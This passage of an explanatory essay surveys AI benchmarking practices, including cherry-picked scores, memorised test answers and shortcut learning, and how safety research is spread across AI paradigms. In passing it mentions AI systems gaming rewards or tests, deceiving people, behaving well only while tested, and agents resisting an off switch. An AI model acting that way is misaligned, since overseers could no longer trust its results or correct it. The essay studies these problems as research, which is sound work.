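| Little progress, then a burst | 241 | 22% |

A community's chance of setting a record depends partly on when it starts working on a benchmark, because even an excellent team can improve little on scores that are close to the maximum. A fair comparison of communities would need to account for both timing and resources.

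Ott and colleagues wrote that their analysis mainly described how benchmarking is practised and was less informative about gains in AI capability. In separate work, they had compared medical benchmarks with what clinicians wanted from AI. They found no benchmarks for some of the most urgent needs, such as help with documentation and administrative work, so a system that met those needs could not set a record by doing so.

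In the 2025 JRC review, Eriksson and colleagues, including Gómez, question whether high scores show the abilities they appear to show. They reviewed roughly 110 studies published between 2014 and 2024 and grouped the criticisms under nine headings, including poor data, commercial pressure and the gaming of results. In one example, a system appeared to recognise collapsed lungs in X-rays but had learned to spot the chest drains that doctors use to treat them. Its performance fell by more than 20% without the images that contained drains. In another, GPT-4 regularly solved easy programming problems published before 5 September 2021 but failed every one published later, which suggests that it had memorised the earlier answers.

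The reviewers started from one well-known critical paper and followed its references and citations, keeping only work that mainly discussed problems with benchmarks. This was a sensible way to collect kinds of failure from many disciplines, but it cannot show how common they are. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, is more favourable. It argues that machine learning has advanced mainly through competition on leaderboards, so anyone who accepts that AI has made real progress must accept that benchmarks have in some sense worked. It adds that this is an observation made in hindsight, with little theory behind it. Both views can be right, since competition can advance a whole field even if many individual scores are misleading.

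### When developers choose which scores to publicise

The 2021 study relied on a public list of results, including many that set no record. Since then, AI developers have largely switched from announcing new results in peer-reviewed papers to announcing them in press releases and company blogs. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) examined 139 model releases from 2025 by 11 developers, including OpenAI, Google, Alibaba and DeepSeek. It found 231 different benchmarks in the announcements. Of these, 146 (63%) appeared in only one developer's announcements, and 89 appeared in only one release.

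Developers did share some tests. The most popular was AIME 2025, based on a mathematics competition, which appeared in 47% of the announcements that cited any benchmark. To rank popularity, Baack and colleagues multiplied the number of developers using a benchmark by the number of releases that mentioned it, and took the square root. This prevents a company with many releases from making its favourite test look like an industry standard. For example, a benchmark that nine developers mention in 16 releases scores 12, while one that a single developer mentions in 36 releases scores 6.

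Developers who used the same test did not always agree on what it measured. LiveCodeBench was designed to test programming, but only 54% of the announcements that used it presented it that way. Other announcements listed it under reasoning or the ability to act as an agent, and Alibaba sometimes listed it under "text".

Selective publication makes it much harder to say who holds a record. Suppose two companies test their models on the same ten benchmarks and each wins five. If each announces only its wins, each will appear to lead on every benchmark it reports. Papers With Code was also incomplete, but it listed competing results side by side, so readers could see some of the losses.

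Developers also increasingly write the tests, according to Baack and colleagues, who counted 36 benchmarks that a developer had wholly or partly created and then used on its own models. More than half of these dated from 2025. Across all the benchmarks, 44% of authors had industry affiliations and 39% had academic ones. For benchmarks published in 2025, the figures were 49% and 33%. These figures suggest a trend, but the dataset covers only one year of announcements, so it compares new benchmarks with older ones still in use in 2025 and can't show which ones developers were choosing in 2021.

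Known errors did not seem to deter developers from citing a benchmark. In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse reported that published evidence directly contradicted about 29% of the answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a popular test of expert knowledge. More than 60% of the announcements that mentioned the test came after that report. None of the 231 benchmarks dealt with bias, potential harms or safety. However, Baack and colleagues note that developers usually put such results in model cards, the more technical documents that accompany a release, which the study did not cover.

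Baack and colleagues conclude that benchmarks in announcements now serve as marketing as much as measurement. This would seriously hinder anyone repeating the 2021 study. To work out which communities are most likely to set records, researchers need to know about failed attempts, which companies have little reason to include in a press release.

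## Which kinds of AI does safety research cover?

The collaborators also used published documents to study research on AI safety, which deals with the harms that AI may cause. In 2020 they concluded that safety researchers concentrated on certain kinds of AI and did too little to prepare for future ones. The project funded by the Future of Life Institute had started from the idea that AI's benefits and risks take very different forms under different *paradigms*, or ways of conceiving and building AI, so it was natural to ask which paradigms safety research covered.

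### A map of the field

Identifying the parts of AI that safety researchers neglect first requires a map of the whole field. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues attempted one in *The Facets of Artificial Intelligence* (2018). They used the papers that AAAI and IJCAI, two long-running general AI conferences, accepted between 1997 and 2017, and about 50 years of documents from AI Topics, an archive that a program called NewsFinder compiles automatically. AI Topics later supplied the document counts for the study of AI and jobs.

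They matched keywords and tags to twelve areas, such as planning and game theory, and calculated each area's share of the documents for each year. Only machine learning's share rose clearly in both sources, most steeply in the 2010s. The share fell for knowledge representation, the study of how to store facts so that a program can reason with them. An area's share can fall without the area shrinking if the total number of papers grows. Some changes followed a single event. Chess, for example, featured prominently in the 1980s and 1990s, then faded after IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov.

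Because techniques and tasks go in and out of fashion, the researchers proposed nine broader dimensions, which they called *facets*. Each facet ranges between two or more extremes, called "edges". The last column below gives the edge that became more prominent in AI Topics, where the researchers named one.

| Facet | Edges | Gained ground |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | techniques, applications, tasks | applications |
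| Referent (the model for intelligence) | human, universal | none named |
| Generality | specific, general | specific |
| Location (where a system starts and ends) | integration, distribution | none named |
| Embodiment | physical, virtual | virtual |
| Paradigm | discrete, continuous, probabilistic | continuous |
| Actor | academia, industry, government, independent | industry |
| Character | empirical, theoretical | empirical |
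| Nature | technology, engineering, science, philosophy | technology |

Large language models, which can translate, write programs and answer questions on almost any subject, have since reversed the trend towards specific systems. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues had warned against using their plots to forecast, because some trends peak and others come in cycles.

The researchers also warned that people who govern a field tend to reinforce its dominant approach, and may even mistake deep learning for all of machine learning, or machine learning for all of AI. They suggested using the counts to find important but unpopular areas that deserved support, so that the field would be ready if the dominant approach stalled. Their later work applied much the same reasoning to safety.

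### Which properties of a system bear on safety

A safety paper usually studies one problem in one kind of system, such as whether an operator can interrupt a reinforcement-learning agent (a program that learns by trial and error from rewards). In *Surveying Safety-relevant AI Characteristics* (2019), Hernández-Orallo and colleagues worried that much of the field was considering an even narrower kind of system, an agent that acts in separate time steps, learns by small adjustments to its numerical parameters, and tries to maximise a given quantity. They noted that *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, an influential 2016 research agenda, covered reinforcement learning and supervised learning (learning from labelled examples) and assumed that similar problems would arise elsewhere.

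To make that assumption testable, they listed properties that any AI system might have. Ten were already known, or strongly suspected, to matter for safety:

- **Internal properties:** whether people can interpret the system's goals and behaviour, whether it runs for long periods without a reset, whether it has a model of itself, and whether it tends to modify itself.
- **Effects of the environment on the system:** whether it adapts to feedback, whether it can reach its own code or the source of its rewards, whether it can change its input and output channels, and whether an operator can intervene.
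- **Effects of the system on the environment:** whether it can act physically, and whether people rely on it to prevent harm, as they might in an energy grid.

The researchers then drew up a wider list from cybernetics, machine learning and safety engineering to guide future research. Its eight groups are interaction, computation, integration, anticipation, supervision, modification, motivation and achievement.

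Interaction includes timing. In most safety research on reinforcement learning, the agent and its environment take turns, but a robot in a busy street has to deal with events at any moment. Computation concerns what a system can calculate in principle; a planner that can repeat steps without limit may never stop, and may use more and more resources. Integration covers what the system depends on, such as a satellite positioning signal that could fail.

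Anticipation is the ability to predict the results of an action. DQN, DeepMind's program for playing Atari games, achieved high scores without a model of the game, so it could not predict that a move would get its player killed. Having a model does not always make a system safer, though. A system that understands what people believe can avoid misunderstandings, but may also become better at deceiving them.

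Supervision covers how people correct a system, and modification covers how the system can change. Motivation is what the system tries to maximise, whereas achievement is whether it completes its task. In the researchers' example of a maze, the system may aim to get out as fast as possible, while competition judges score it on how rarely it steps on the same square twice, so it can get out quickly and still lose.

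### How a tested system becomes an untested one

Earlier tests can be weaker evidence of safety when a system runs without being reset. Suppose testers run a household robot for one hour, reset it, and repeat this 1,000 times without a dangerous failure. By a standard rule of thumb, they can be 95% confident that it would fail dangerously in fewer than about three in 1,000 such runs. If a family then leaves the robot on for 30 days, only the first of those 720 hours resembles the tests. During the rest, small errors can build up, parts can fail, and the home can change, for instance when a baby starts to crawl.

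A household robot that keeps learning after testing soon differs from the version that testers approved. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues warn that a late change to a well-tested system can make all the testing worthless, and cite OpenAI's bots for the video game Dota 2 as an example. However, a ban on learning outside the laboratory would rule out many useful products, including personal assistants that adapt to their owners.

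Engineers sometimes compromise by limiting how long an adaptive system runs before they reset it or erase what it has stored. In the invented example, a nightly reset would let the testers run 24-hour trials that match how the family uses the robot, but the robot would lose what it learned each day.

The survey is a useful checklist, but it does not estimate how much each property adds to the danger. The researchers also acknowledged that they had not fully covered performance, autonomy and generality.

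### Artefacts and techniques

In *AI Paradigms and AI Safety* (2020), the same four researchers and Jess Whittlestone distinguish two senses of "paradigm". An *artefact* is a kind of system that people build, and a *technique* is a method for building it. A translation program, for instance, is an artefact. Its developers can write grammar rules by hand or train a neural network, and they can use the same kind of network in a robot.

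The distinction between artefact and technique helps show which systems a safety result applies to. A machine needs a body to crush someone's hand, whatever technique its designers used, so this danger depends on the artefact. The difficulty of understanding a neural network's calculations depends on the technique, and arises whether the network is used in a spam filter or a robot. Other problems depend on both. For example, a system can tamper with its rewards only if it can act on the world and learns from rewards.

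The researchers then used research and media documents from AI Topics to examine how safety research was spread across artefacts and techniques. In *AI Paradigms and AI Safety*, they reported that it was "heavily weighted towards certain research paradigms" and did not look far enough ahead. They asked safety researchers to state which artefacts and techniques each problem applies to, which would make gaps easier to find.

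These two criticisms need different evidence. Showing that safety research leans towards a technique requires a comparison with AI research in general. Suppose that reinforcement learning appeared in 20% of safety documents. If it also appeared in 20% of all AI documents, safety researchers would be following the field, but if it appeared in only 5%, they would be giving it four times its share. Showing that safety research fails to anticipate techniques requires dates, to see whether safety work on a technique began before or after the technique became common. It also requires a view on how much effort future systems deserve, which can't be determined by counting documents.

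### What the counts can miss

Documents appear some time after the research they describe, so an archive makes a field look less forward-looking than it is. The media documents in AI Topics may add to this effect, because journalists often write about products already in use.

The safety field was also young. Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020) analysed its publications and found that activity increased significantly only from 2015. Safety researchers therefore had little chance to write about methods that had already declined by then, such as knowledge representation. A lack of such papers may reflect when the field began more than a decision to ignore those methods, although the gap would still matter if the methods came back into use.

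Labels are probably the bigger problem, because people disagree about what AI safety is. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) criticises researchers and organisations that equate the field with concerns about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people across most tasks. This definition treats work on bias, misinformation and privacy as marginal, even though that work also aims to prevent harm from AI.

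Robots are another example. *From bits to atoms* (2026), a survey of safety in AI systems with bodies, describes a long tradition of hazard analysis and backup systems for industrial robots, and of limits on force and pressure for robots that work beside people. Much of that work may not use the term "AI safety". A search that misses it would make robots look neglected and exaggerate the imbalance.

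The vocabulary also changes over time. "Mechanistic interpretability", the attempt to work out how a neural network produces its results, has become prominent recently. But *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a literature review, points out that researchers have developed interpretability methods since the rise of deep learning, often under the name "explainable AI". Counting only the newer term would show a sudden rise in interest that is partly a change of name.

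### Is it wrong to concentrate on the current paradigm?

Even if the finding of imbalance is accurate, it does not show that safety researchers chose badly. The 2019 survey cites a blog post that makes the case for worrying, *Conceptual issues in AI safety* (Gauthier, 2018). Gauthier doubted that solving the safety problems of the next few years would help with those of the distant future, because a different kind of technology might replace today's before then. How much to invest in present-day safety work should therefore depend on how long one expects the current paradigm to last.

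Krakovna and Jan Leike, two safety researchers, discussed this objection at a conference session that Krakovna described in *Discussion on the machine learning approach to AI safety* (2018). The machine learning approach focuses on problems that researchers expect in advanced AI and can already study in current systems. Its great advantage is that researchers can run experiments, since they cannot test a safety method on a kind of AI that does not exist.

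Google DeepMind makes the opposing case most openly in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025). Its researchers assume that the current way of developing the most advanced AI will remain dominant for the foreseeable future. They argue that large increases in computing power, data and algorithmic efficiency have driven progress so far, and that further increases will probably bring meaningful gains. They therefore want an "anytime" approach, one that developers could put in place at any point. Since they expect future systems to rely on learning and search, they prioritize judging accurately whether an AI system's actions are good or bad.

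The assumption has held so far, and Gauthier's argument does not directly contradict it. Google DeepMind's evidence concerns the near future, while Gauthier was writing about distant problems. Much of the disagreement is about when dangerous systems will arrive.

A simple model shows what is at stake. Let p be the chance that the current paradigm still dominates when dangerous systems arrive, t the fraction of today's safety work that would carry over to a new paradigm, and q the chance that researchers who study an alternative have picked the right one. The values of the two kinds of work are then:

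current paradigm = p + (1 − p)t

alternatives = (1 − p)q

With the invented numbers p = 0.7, t = 0.3 and q = 0.2, work on the current paradigm has a value of 0.79 and work on alternatives 0.06. If every doubling of effort brings the same gain within each area, effort is best divided in proportion to these values, or about 93% and 7%. If p falls to 0.3, the share for alternatives rises to about 22%. Concentrating heavily on the current paradigm can therefore be sensible even for someone who expects it to change, but leaving almost nothing for alternatives is harder to defend.

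AI companies seem to have published little research on alternatives to deep learning that might be fundamentally safer. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) counts just two such papers. Universities and non-profit organisations may do more of this research.

Another reason to study alternatives is that they might be safer, whether or not anyone expects them to replace deep learning. Developers currently judge a deep-learning system safe largely because they have looked for dangerous behaviour and found none, which is weak evidence if a future system could behave well only during testing. Supporters of an approach called Guaranteed Safe AI want to specify the desired outcomes precisely and prove mathematically that a system meets them. They are trying to create a safer paradigm, whereas Gauthier was concerned that a new one might arrive by itself.

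### How the warning has aged

The arrival of language models soon partly tested the 2019 warning. Chatbots learn mostly by predicting text and reply when a user writes to them, so research on keeping a game-playing agent from resisting its off switch is of little direct use for preventing a chatbot from inventing court cases. Safety researchers who had worked only on game-playing agents had to adapt.

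But the main change was in the kind of system being studied. Developers still train neural networks by making small adjustments to their parameters, and they use reinforcement learning to refine language models. Many of the old problems carried over. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces current work on alignment, interpretability and AI control back to the 2016 agenda. That agenda listed five problems: harmful side effects, "reward hacking" (earning a reward without doing the intended job), oversight of systems whose work is hard to check, safe exploration, and conditions that differ from those in training. Google DeepMind is working on a version of the oversight problem when it looks for a reliable way to judge an AI system's actions.

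The assumption that Hernández-Orallo and colleagues questioned has therefore held up fairly well. But it has not yet been tested by a change of technique, the harder case that worried Gauthier.

Some of the properties in the 2019 survey matter more now than they did for early chatbots, because AI companies are building language models into agents that plan and act by themselves. An agent that keeps a memory and works for days without a reset raises the same problem as the household robot, since testing it in short conversations provides little evidence about how it will behave later.

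Safety research now covers much more than reinforcement-learning agents. In *AI Safety for Everyone*, the largest group of methods includes ways to make classifiers resist noisy data, attacks that expose a system's weaknesses, ways to make neural networks "unlearn" something, and ways to help systems cope with unfamiliar data. Reviews make up a substantial part of the literature, and some of them discuss problems that are still hypothetical. Yet the methods mostly belong to machine learning, so the range of problems has widened more clearly than the range of techniques.

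Safety still depends on the artefact when the technique stays the same, and robots are an example. *From bits to atoms* treats a robot's behaviour, including its alignment with human values, as a newer concern that adds to the older engineering ones. A home robot that takes instructions through a language model needs a limit on the force of its arm as well as good judgement about which instructions to refuse.
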